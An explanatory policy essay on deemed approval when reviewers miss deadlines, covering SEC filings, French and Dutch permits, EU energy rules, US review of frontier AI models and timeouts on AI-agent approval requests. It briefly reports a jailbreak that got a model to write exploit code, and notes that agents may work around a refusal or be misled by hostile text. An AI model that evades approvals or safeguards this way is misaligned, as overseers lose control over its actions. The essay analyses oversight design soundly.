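Section 8(a) has no such adjustment, so the period stayed at 20 days even when the agency was almost empty. A shutdown is also public, so a company with something to hide can choose that moment to file. Nothing in the rule limited the route to companies that were "ready to go", though Atkins said it helped only those. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the SEC's guidance only urged companies to deal with important staff comments before removing the delaying amendment. About a quarter of the 132 filings were new ones rather than amendments, though staff may have seen some of those earlier as confidential drafts.

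The absence of review was less dangerous than it would be for a building permit, because each company had to choose this route, state its choice in the filing and leave the document in public view for 20 days. MapLight also warned buyers that the SEC might later order changes or halt the offering, so investors could take that risk into account. The neighbors of a data center in Muncy Township had no comparable warning. But most of the companies going public this way were very small, and small companies usually have fewer analysts checking their claims.

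Pausing every clock during a shutdown would be safer, but it would hold up companies whose review was nearly finished. A better rule would pause the 20 days unless staff had already completed a round of comments. It would need an exception for routine resales by public companies, which staff often don't review. Dunshee (2026) reported that funding lapsed again on January 31, 2026, and that the SEC offered the same route with the same relief on pricing.

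### Undoing a merger and stopping an offering

A stop order can prevent most of the harm from a fund or a resale filing, because those sales continue for months. It does much less after an initial public offering, because the company usually sells all the offered shares at once. By the time staff return, buyers have paid and the shares are trading between investors. Buyers can still sue the company and its underwriters for their losses if the registration statement was false, which gives both a reason to be careful even when SEC staff aren't reviewing filings.

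Completed mergers are harder to reverse. The companies combine staff, share secrets and close duplicate plants, and the market changes. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in 2020 to undo the purchase. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Facebook, by then renamed Meta, because the agency hadn't shown that the company was still a monopoly in a market that now included TikTok. Customers who pay higher prices after a merger may also never learn what they would have paid without it, while investors at least know what they paid for their shares.

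An overloaded merger agency should therefore try to act before a merger closes. DOJ announced in 2026 that it had returned to targeted second requests, which should need less work from both sides. If filings surge again, a narrow request about one doubtful market would protect customers better than a warning letter, because the parties couldn't close until they had answered it. Such requests would also delay some good deals, so the agencies should send them only when a merger worries them, not whenever they haven't had time to read a filing.

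## Silence as consent in France and the Netherlands

In 2013 France made approval by silence the general rule for requests to its administration, then exempted two thirds of the procedures it had counted. In 2010 the Netherlands began granting many building and environmental permits automatically when a municipality missed its deadline, and it stopped doing so in January 2024. Both countries set a default for many kinds of decision at once, so their exemptions show where legislators were unwilling to treat silence as approval.

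### France reverses a rule from 1864

For almost 150 years, an unanswered request to a French authority usually counted as refused. An 1864 decree introduced this rule for certain appeals to ministers, and a 1900 law made it general. Under the law of November 12, 2013, two months of silence normally means acceptance. The government introduced the change by amending a bill already before parliament, with no impact study. Deguergue (2015) writes in *Le silence … en droit administratif français* that legal scholars were united against it.

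Treating silence as consent was meant to make officials answer sooner, because their silence might approve something illegal. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, gave this explanation in its reply to ACA-Europe's survey of European courts, *Le juge et l'administration inerte. Le pouvoir discrétionnaire administratif* (2023).

The rule took effect for the national government in November 2014, and for local authorities and social security bodies a year later. Two senators reviewed the first stage, Portelli and Sueur (2015), in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*. They reported how the government had sorted its 3,600 procedures:

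| What silence means | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Approval after two months | 730 |
| Approval after a longer period, up to a year | 470 |
| Refusal, on grounds in the law itself, such as public order or national security | 1,800 |
| Refusal, because of the decision's subject or for "good administration" | 600 |

Before the reform, silence meant approval in about 400 procedures, including most building permits, so the law tripled the number. But only a fifth of all procedures follow the law's two-month rule. These are counts of procedures, not applications, and a single procedure may cover a handful of requests a year or many thousands.

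### A French request by date

Suppose a sports club sends the prefect, the state's local representative, a request for official approval on March 1, 2027. If the usual two-month deadline applies and the prefect doesn't answer, the club is approved on May 1. It can ask for a certificate as proof, but the approval is valid without one.

If the club writes to the town hall by mistake, the two months start only when the request reaches the prefect. The town hall has to forward it but faces no penalty for failing to. For procedures where silence means refusal, the clock starts when the first office receives the request, even if that is the wrong office. Sueur suggested using that starting point for both kinds of procedure, which would be fairer to applicants, but requests could then be approved without the right office ever seeing them.

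The state has until September 1 to withdraw the club's approval, and can do so only if the approval was illegal. This limits the damage from an illegal approval, but it leaves an honest applicant unsure for four months. It doesn't help where the approval was lawful but unwise, because officials can't use the four months to make a discretionary decision they failed to make in time.

Neighbors and other third parties can challenge an approval by silence in court, just as they can an ordinary one. If a French authority would have to publicize an explicit approval, it must also publish the application in advance, with the date on which it will be approved if the authority doesn't respond. California, by contrast, long made approval by silence depend on public notice. Advance publication in France gives neighbors time to object, but the office responsible for it is the same one that may have lost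 track of the application.

### What the reviews found

Portelli and Sueur judged the reform broadly positive for the national government and expected it to speed up answers. They gave no figures on response times, refusals or how many approvals had come from silence, so their review can't show whether the rule worked.

Their main criticism was that people couldn't tell which rule applied. If a parent asks to move a child to another school partway through a course, two months of silence counts as approval. For a school outside the family's catchment area, it takes three months. If the child later applies for a preparatory class for France's elite colleges, two months of silence counts as refusal. An application for a room in a university residence is refused after eight months of silence.

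The government had published a list of procedures where silence means approval, but the exceptions were spread over 42 decrees. The Council of State had suggested applying the rule to whole areas of government at a time, which would have been easier to follow, but the government didn't take the advice. The senators asked for a single list of exceptions, an audit of each ministry and fewer exceptions for "good administration", a ground that Portelli called vague. Another senator, Pierre-Yves Collombat, thought the reform had made matters more complicated and called it legislation for publicity.

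In its reply, the Council of State attributes most delay to authorities that receive more requests than their staff can handle. It explains that some exceptions to the rule exist because officials would struggle to meet the deadline and silence might approve something illegal. These exceptions are a sensible precaution, but they remove the pressure from some of the slowest procedures, where applicants most need it, and leave the rule to apply mainly where officials would probably have answered in time anyway.

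In April 2025 the French lower house debated an article that would restrict the administration's power to make exceptions, starting in 2027. One deputy wanted it to start a year earlier, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 29 avril 2025* (2025). In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, left-wing deputies proposed replacing the article with a study of the staff needed to extend the rule without lowering the quality of decisions. It makes sense to study staffing first, because with too few staff, removing an exception replaces late decisions with approvals of applications nobody has read, as the American chemicals rule did before 2016.

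### The Dutch permit by operation of law

In December 2009 the Netherlands added a deemed-approval procedure to its General Administrative Law Act, but it applies only where another law adopts it. Parliament adopted it for large numbers of permits, according to the Dutch Council of State's reply in ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023). From October 2010 these included ordinary building and environmental permits, which a municipality had to decide on within eight weeks, a deadline it could extend by six weeks. Larger projects went through a six-month procedure without deemed approval.

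Dutch lawyers call the rule *lex silencio positivo*. When parliament debated in 2011 whether to extend it to more laws, Sharon Gesthuizen of the Socialist Party joked that the bill had a beautiful name and terrible consequences (Tweede Kamer, *Van rechtswege verleende vergunning*, 2011).

Neighbors could still challenge a permit granted by silence, because it counted as an ordinary decision. They could object to the municipality, which then had to consider the plan on its merits, and afterward appeal to a court. Under the 2010 law on these permits, the permit also had no effect until the six weeks for objections had passed or, if someone objected, until the municipality had ruled on the objection.

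Under the Dutch rule, the missed review in effect happened after the approval, and only if somebody asked for it. This works well for a roof extension that blocks the light next door, but much worse for harm that nobody nearby notices, such as a slow leak into groundwater.

There are few reliable figures on how many Dutch permits were granted this way. Late decisions were common across government. The national audit office called them a persistent problem in 2003, and the ombudsman was still reporting them in 2021. But those findings cover decisions as varied as asylum and tax benefits, and they don't show how often municipalities missed the deadline on a building permit application. A low count would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many applications municipalities refused and how many deadlines they extended.

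### Why the Netherlands dropped it

Under the Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, applicants no longer get a permit automatically when the authority misses its deadline. The best explanation is that the same Act made the eight-week procedure the normal one and moved many complex projects into it. If parliament had kept the old default, projects that had previously needed six months of review and an explicit decision could have gained approval through a missed deadline. By the test of defaults, both p and H would have risen, while reviewers had less time to spot problems.

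Applicants still have two remedies for a late decision, one of which is a daily penalty. Suppose a builder applies on March 1, 2027, and the municipality neither decides nor extends the deadline by April 26. On April 27 the builder sends a notice of default, which gives the municipality two more weeks. From May 12 it owes the builder €23 a day for the first 14 days, €35 a day for the next 14 and €45 a day for the last 14, a total of €1,442.

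The builder can also go to court on May 12. The judge normally rules without a hearing within eight weeks, so by July 7, and orders the municipality to decide within two more weeks. The builder should have a decision by July 21, about 20 weeks after applying, although it may be a refusal.

The penalty is too small to matter much to a municipality facing a difficult apartment project. The court order is a better remedy because it sets a new deadline without approving a plan that nobody has read. Unlike in New South Wales, the court sends the decision back to the office that missed the original deadline, which is cheaper for the builder and keeps the choice with local officials.

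### European law on both sides

EU law pushed both countries toward deemed approval. Under Article 13(4) of the 2006 Services Directive, an application for permission to provide a service counts as granted if the authority doesn't respond in time. A country can choose a different rule if it is justified by an overriding reason of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The Dutch legislature added its 2009 procedure partly to comply with the directive. France's 2013 law has the same effect, though France didn't pass it for that purpose.

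The exception is wide, and French courts have rarely had to interpret it. The directive's preamble also excludes from its scope general planning and building rules that apply equally to businesses and private individuals. This helps explain how the Netherlands could stop granting building permits by silence.

EU environmental law, by contrast, restricts approval by silence. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice held that permits granted by silence were incompatible with directives on waste, water pollution, industrial air pollution and environmental assessment. Those directives require the authorities to examine each application individually. The Habitats Directive similarly allows a project that may affect a protected natural site only after the authority has established that it won't damage the site's integrity, which an authority can't do by letting the deadline pass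 without reading the file.

A business can therefore face both rules. A country may have to treat silence as approval when the business applies for a license to offer a service, but the business can't get a pollution permit for its factory that way.

### Energy permits in 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed faster permits for electricity grids, energy storage, charging stations and renewable energy. Under the proposal, some intermediate steps would count as approved if national authorities didn't respond in time, which EU documents call "tacit approval". Euronews (2026) reported that tacit approval became one of the most contentious parts of the negotiations because governments feared losing power to Brussels.

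In June the member states agreed on a version that let each country decide whether to use deemed approval, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Council of the European Union agrees position on energy grids package* (2026). A provisional deal with the European Parliament on November 18 kept this choice. The deal also sets three-month limits for permits for solar equipment and grid connections, and gives countries a year and a half after formal adoption to write the rules into national law, according to Joule Post's *EU Renewable Energy Permitting Deal Cuts Waits* (2026). On December 2 negotiators reached a provisional agreement on cross-border grids, another part of the package, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026).

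Limiting deemed approval to intermediate steps is much safer than applying it to the whole permit, because someone still has to make the final decision. But the agency that missed its deadline may have been the only one that understood a particular hazard. A country that adopts deemed approval for these steps should therefore let the final reviewer refuse for lack of information, as Maine did with its dam.

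Deadlines may also leave the causes of delay in place. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists understaffed authorities, complex environmental assessments and public opposition among the problems the proposal was meant to address. In comments in the Council of the EU's *Permitting Directive* (2026), one national delegation warned in February that time limits without simpler procedures could add delay and legal uncertainty.

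### Which decisions legislatures exempt

Many French exceptions fit the test of defaults. Silence doesn't count as approval for a gun dealer's license or for access to a sensitive defense site, but it can for a child repeating a school year. The rules for scrapyards are especially well judged. An operator's first license counts as refused after 18 months of silence, while a renewal counts as approved. A licensed operator has a record that officials can check, so p is probably lower, and refusing the renewal by accident could close a working business.

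Other exceptions have little to do with danger. Silence has to mean refusal wherever applicants compete for limited places, because a university, for example, can't make room for every student whose application it left unanswered. Claims for money from the state are also exempt, apart from some social security requests such as reimbursement for dental care. This protects taxpayers, but it also means that the state pays nothing by default when it owes the money.

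Exceptions made for administrative convenience are the hardest to justify. A disabled student's request for changes to a course counts as refused if nobody answers. Approving it by mistake would usually do little harm, while a wrongful refusal could delay the student's studies by a year. The student can go to court after two months, but by then much of the term may be over.

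## Time limits on government review of AI models and AI waivers

Unlike France and the Netherlands, the United States hasn't settled in advance what an official's silence would mean for new AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but the order doesn't specify what happens when that period ends. Under a bill called the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, a federal agency would be presumed to have no objection to an AI company's request for a waiver of a rule if the agency didn't answer within 90 days, or 120 with an extension.

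### What the 30 days cover

The order deals with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides, based on classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a developer may have to ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.

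If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are outside organizations that get the model early, and the developer chooses them together with the government.

If a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on March 31, 2027, the government could have it from March 1. This period is counted back from a release date that the developer picks, whereas a permit deadline is counted forward from an application. The government has no application to decide here. If NSA staff are still testing on March 31, nothing in the order extends the period, makes the developer wait, or clears the model. The developer can presumably go ahead, because it took part voluntarily.

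Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves intact any powers agencies have under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither a developer nor anyone else can sue under it over a review that runs late or never takes place. The closest parallel is the merger rule, under which companies can close their deal when the waiting period ends but the government can still challenge it later.

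An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump postponed signing it in May, hours before the ceremony. Officials had been fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the program should be, and industry representatives argued that 90 days would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The cut to 30 days may be smaller than it looks, because the signed order counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, whereas the draft, by Gizmodo's account, counted back from its wider release. The signed order also doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have the model before everyone else does.

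### The restrictions of June 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for these reviews. The government restricted three models before the framework existed.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

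The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It also said that in the weeks before the launch, it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. If Anthropic's own account is right, the government helped test the safeguards before release and still stepped in three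 days afterward.

The controls lasted until June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit access to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's (2026) *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. At first those partners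 could use the model only through OpenAI's developer interface and its coding tool, Codex, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9.

| Model | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Days | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 26, for selected US organizations | 14 | Export controls |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 | Export controls |
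| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | Request |

All three restrictions lasted less than 30 days, but the order's 30-day period wouldn't have covered any of them, because it ends when a model reaches its first outside partners. GPT-5.6 had already reached that point, and the two Anthropic models were already in use. A developer could therefore give the government the full 30 days and still wait an unknown time before selling the model to the public.

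### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the framework by August 3 and went over it with companies the next day, but then decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order doesn't require publication. The framework may well contain a rule for reviews that run past 30 days, but developers outside the process can't find out. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

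A White House official defended the decision not to publish the evaluation framework, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller AI labs were unhappy too (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By September a coalition from both left and right was asking the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview.

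The administration could publish the rules on how long a review lasts and what happens when the time is up, and still keep the benchmarks classified. There is a fair argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that labs could try to "game" them to get around regulation. But knowing the rules on timing would not help a lab cheat on the tests.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how long reviews have taken since June. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and there was no sign of a long hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 3, after OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety tests (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Late that month it pulled its planned release of GPT-6.1 after widespread security worries (Hale,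 *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026). Neither delay is evidence that a government review ran past 30 days. No such overrun has been publicly established, but one could easily go unnoticed because the order doesn't require anyone to announce when a review starts or ends.

### Is it licensing in effect?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the June cases support him. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick had also wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

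Some of the president's allies disliked this as much as civil liberties groups did. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access departed from the strategy of winning a race with China through innovation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported both comments and noted that Chinese labs face no such limit.

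The administration responds that the process is voluntary. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman calling the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the government had stepped in because of that model's capabilities and wasn't becoming stricter in general.

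For the June models, the critics have the better case. Anthropic had no choice about the export controls. OpenAI received only a request, but it came about two weeks after the government took a rival's products off the market, so refusing would have been risky. Chemical companies consent to suspending EPA's clock for much the same reason. Whether the description still fits depends on what the framework contains and how often officials use export controls again.

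A real licensing law might suit the developers better, because it would have to state the grounds for stopping a model and would normally let the company appeal. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. OpenAI was less supportive, writing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

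### How long an evaluation needs

Some tests can go faster if a developer buys more computing power. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to have its own systems attack GPT-5.6. That would take about three days on 10,000 GPUs. But OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by people, which is harder to speed up.

Testers' access matters as well as their time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably bring out better performance. Such a tester may conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when the model only lacked the right tools. The order provides for government "access" but doesn't define it. Anthropic has since offered government testers access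 to its models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff, which would let testers do more in 30 days.

Finding a hole in the safeguards is harder to schedule, because nobody knows in advance whether there is one. Suppose a jailbreak takes testers an average of T hours to find, and that they are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they miss it in t hours is

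e^(−t/T).

Twenty testers working 40 hours a week put in about 3,400 hours in 30 days and 10,300 in 90. If T is 2,000 hours, they have an 18% chance of missing the jailbreak in 30 days and less than 1% in 90. Cutting the period to 30 days therefore made them much more likely to miss a jailbreak like that. If T is 20,000 hours, the chance of missing it is 84% in 30 days and still 60% in 90.

After release, many more people look for flaws in the model's safeguards. If 10,000 users each spend an hour a day trying to break the model, they will find the harder jailbreak in about two days on average. The formula is crude, since it treats a casual user and a professional as equally skilled, but it helps explain how outsiders could find a flaw within three days of a launch that followed thousands of hours of testing. Thirty days is probably enough to learn whether a model has a known dangerous ability,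 but no fixed period is long enough to show that its safeguards have no gaps. The government therefore also needs some way to respond after release.

### What can be undone

The government had a way to stop people using Fable 5 after its release. Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls or rents, and customers send their requests there. By the day after the Commerce Department's letter, the company had shut off the model, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This stopped further use, but it also cut off Americans whom the directive didn't cover, and it couldn't take back anything the model had already written for an attacker.

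A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, which anyone needs to run it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat weights as one of several parts of an AI system that can be open or closed, alongside source code, data and system prompts. Weights are the part that matters for recall, because people who have downloaded them can run the model on their own machines, and no directive to the developer will switch those copies off. They can also leave out the classifiers that screen requests, since these are separate systems, so a new classifier like the one that brought Fable 5 back would not restrict them.

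The default when a deadline lapses should therefore differ between closed models and models with public weights. Suppose blocking a good model for a month costs $50 million, and a harmful one does $500 million of damage before the developer can withdraw it. By the test of defaults, permission is the better default if the chance of harm is below 9%. If the developer can't withdraw the model and the damage reaches $50 billion, the limit falls to 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the limit falls as the potential damage grows. When a review of a closed model runs over, the developer should be free to release the model while testing continues. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the release should wait for a finding, and a court should be able to order the government to make one by a set date, as Dutch judges do with late permits.

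Such a hold does little good if people can already download an equally capable model. In June, Axios cited two security evaluations showing that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, and many leading Chinese models have public weights. H should count only the harm a new model makes possible beyond what attackers can already do. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 when it showed that older models could reproduce the Amazon findings. The argument is weaker when a lab releases a model well ahead of the rest.

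A developer's staff can also start using a model before the order's 30 days begin, because that period is counted back from the model's release to outside partners. OpenAI says its staff had been using Astra for weeks before its launch.

### The SANDBOX Act's presumption of no objection

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, in September 2025. It would let an AI company seek a waiver of a federal rule that hinders a product. The company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), describing the risks and how it planned to reduce them. OSTP would then send the request to the agency responsible for the rule.

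If an agency received a request on March 1, 2027, it would have until May 30 to answer, or until June 29 with one extension. If it still hadn't answered by then, it would be presumed not to object. This falls slightly short of deemed approval, because OSTP would still decide whether to grant the waiver. Europe has a similar plan for energy permits, in which silence would count as approval for intermediate steps while someone else makes the final decision. But OSTP is a small policy office and is unlikely to know as much as the agency about a rule on car brakes or medical devices.

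OSTP could also override an agency that refused. Under most permit clocks, a reviewer who runs out of time can protect herself by denying the application. Here the company could take that denial to OSTP, and a refusal written in a hurry, without reading the file, would be easy to overturn. An agency would have to examine a request properly to have much chance of stopping it.

Cruz and his supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and block products for reasons that no longer apply. Changing a rule can take years, while a temporary waiver would let a company try the product under supervision and show Congress which rules need rewriting. They also argue that American companies need this freedom to stay ahead of China. The case is reasonable where a mistaken waiver would do little damage, as with a rule that requires a human signature on a form.

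Critics warn that companies could win waivers by filing more requests than an agency can read. Suppose an agency has the staff to review 50 requests in 120 days, and the industry files 200 at once. The agency reads 50, and the other 150 go to OSTP with the agency presumed to have no objection. If the agency instead refuses those 150 unread, they still reach OSTP on appeal. A shutdown like the one in October 2025 would leave even more requests unread if the clock kept running while reviewers were at home.

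No one can test this unless the bill becomes law. Companies might hold back, since each waiver has to fit a particular product and a flood of weak requests could annoy OSTP. But 200 requests could arrive without anyone planning it. Companies reported more than 3,500 deals in fiscal 2021, enough to overwhelm the antitrust agencies. The FCC's rule for small antennas leaves cities open to the same problem because it gives them no extra time for a large batch.

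A cap on each company's pending requests would deal with deliberate flooding. It wouldn't help if many companies filed at once, so the clock should also pause when an agency's queue passes a set length. Congress could exempt health and safety rules from the presumption, as France did for decisions where approval by default might allow something dangerous. An agency that missed the deadline on an exempt request would still have to answer the company, and OSTP could press for an answer without treating the delay as consent.

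The bill hasn't become law, and it expires with the current Congress in early January. Democrats will then control the Senate, so Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which handles the bill. A new version would need support from Democrats, who are much less inclined to let the White House waive federal rules for AI companies.

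## AI agents whose approval requests time out

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files, sending messages or paying bills. Many agents must ask a person before taking certain steps, and the person may not answer. A permit office has weeks or months to decide, while an agent's reviewer may have five minutes. Whoever set up the agent usually decides what happens when the time runs out, with one line of configuration.

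Most tools handle approval requests similarly. The agent proposes an action, such as a payment, and the software around the model checks it against a list of rules. If a rule calls for approval, the software pauses the action, notifies someone and starts a timer. If the person answers in time, the software follows the answer. If not, a setting determines whether the action goes ahead (lapse into execution) or not (lapse into cancellation).

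### What the tools do when nobody answers

Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of five programs tested on this point wait indefinitely for approval. The work then stalls until someone returns. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* treats a missing timeout policy as a design mistake. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe outcome, which typically means blocking the action.

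Defaults differ among systems that have a timer. The table draws on documentation published by five companies and projects: Agno's *Timeout*, HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, SafeAI's *Approval Workflows*, Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*.

| Tool | Wait, unless changed | What happens on expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Agno | No limit | If the developer sets a limit, the workflow is cancelled by default; the developer can choose approve or skip instead |
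| HiveMQ | 5 minutes | The action runs by default; the developer can choose skip or reject |
| SafeAI | 1 hour | Denied by default; the developer can choose allow |
| Temporal (example) | 5 minutes | Cancelled |
| Cloudflare (example) | 7 days | The workflow stops with an error |

HiveMQ, whose agents can adjust and stop factory equipment, is the clearest example of a system that carries out an action when nobody answers the approval request. A new HiveMQ agent doesn't ask for approval until a developer turns that feature on. After that, an unanswered request runs after five minutes by default. The company recommends rejecting unanswered requests for high-impact actions such as deleting records, but developers have to set this themselves.

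Agno checks whether the time limit has passed only when the developer's program resumes the paused run, because it has no timer running in the background. A request set to "approve after five minutes" may therefore go through the next morning, when circumstances have changed, or never if nothing resumes the run. In one of Agno's examples, a draft email counts as approved after five minutes and the next step sends it. Temporal's timers, by contrast, keep running through crashes and restarts.

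### A payment on a Friday afternoon

Suppose that at 4 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027, an agent asks to pay a supplier $8,000, and the request times out after one hour. The finance manager has already left.

If the request lapses into execution, the payment goes out at 5 p.m. A supplier with a genuine invoice gets paid on time, but if the account number is wrong, nobody checks it until Monday, and by then the bank may not be able to recover the money.

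If the request lapses into cancellation, it expires at 5 p.m. and the supplier waits. The agent's next step depends on what the software reports. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" may lead a model to retry or work around the refusal, and recommends stating who refused or that nobody was there. An agent told that nobody answered can wait until Monday. If it refiles each time a request expires, the manager will come back to more than 60 expired copies. SafeAI merges identical requests, but by default only when they arrive within five minutes of each other.

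Under escalation, the request goes at 5 p.m. to a second person, who checks the invoice and approves it at 5:20. Cloudflare's example, an expense claim, sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24, so a request made on Friday afternoon would reach the manager on Saturday afternoon.

Escalation still needs a default, because the second reviewer may not answer either. If each reviewer misses one request in ten and their absences are unrelated, both miss one in a hundred. On a holiday weekend their absences are closely related, so the figure could be near one in ten.

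### Reversible and irreversible actions

Under the test of defaults, the better default depends on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose an agent wants to change the alarm threshold on one factory sensor. Such changes are wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong setting costs $200 before someone restores the old one. Blocking a good change costs $50 in wasted output. Letting unanswered requests run costs an average of 0.02 × $200 = $4 each, while blocking them costs 0.98 × $50 = $49, so lapse into execution is better.

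SafeAI's worked example is a $50,000 transfer. Suppose 0.5% of such requests are wrong, the money can't be recovered, and blocking a good transfer costs a $100 late fee. Executing an unanswered request then costs 0.005 × $50,000 = $250 on average, while cancelling it costs 0.995 × $100 = $99.50. Executing would be the better default only if fewer than about one unanswered request in 500 were wrong.

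The loss D from blocking a good action is often small for agents, because an agent can refile in seconds.

The type of action doesn't determine whether it is reversible. HiveMQ suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state, and whether anything outside the system will act on the result first. A customer, for example, may act on an email before the sender can correct it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a tool that applies similar reasoning when the reviewer is software. The tool screens what developers send to coding agents for confidential data. If the screening program doesn't answer within ten seconds, the tool blocks the message, because a leak is permanent and a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

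Cancelling a request when nobody answers can also be dangerous. In another HiveMQ example, an agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check, waits ten minutes, and drops the request if nobody answers, so the line keeps running. Suppose a needless stop costs $20,000, missing a needed one costs $100,000, and 30% of these requests are mistaken. Stopping the line without an answer would then cost $6,000 on average, and leaving it running would cost $70,000. Unless a sudden stop would endanger workers, the agent should stop the line if nobody answers in time.

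### When requests outnumber reviewers

Suppose an agent files 100 requests an hour and people can review 60, taking the oldest first. The backlog grows by 40 an hour until requests start to expire, which happens after two and a half hours if the limit is one hour and after 20 hours if it is eight. From then on, 40 requests an hour expire in both cases, and the requests that people do answer have waited almost the full limit.

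A longer limit does help with a burst. If the agent stops after eight hours, it has filed 800 requests, which reviewers who keep working can answer in 13 hours and 20 minutes. None of the requests expires under an eight-hour limit, while 260 expire under a one-hour limit.

If 2% of requests are harmful and requests run automatically when they time out, about eight harmful actions run unread every ten hours. Cancelling timed-out requests instead prevents this, but the queue may grow. If the agent resubmits the 40 requests that timed out in one hour, 140 requests arrive in the next hour and 80 of them time out.

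Sorting by risk helps much more than a longer limit. Suppose fixed rules mark 20 of every 100 requests as high-risk, and those 20 include 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewers read them first and then get through 40 of the other 80. The 40 that lapse contain about one harmful action every ten hours, compared with eight every ten hours without sorting. The team could also stop sending low-risk requests to reviewers, which would leave three minutes for each high-risk one.

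The sorting has to be reliable. AWS recommends fixed rules over a language model that has read the emails and web pages behind the request, because hostile text in them could cause the model to mark a dangerous request as safe. HiveMQ allows an agent's own confidence score to be one factor in how much review an action gets, so an action the agent is wrongly confident about may get the least review.

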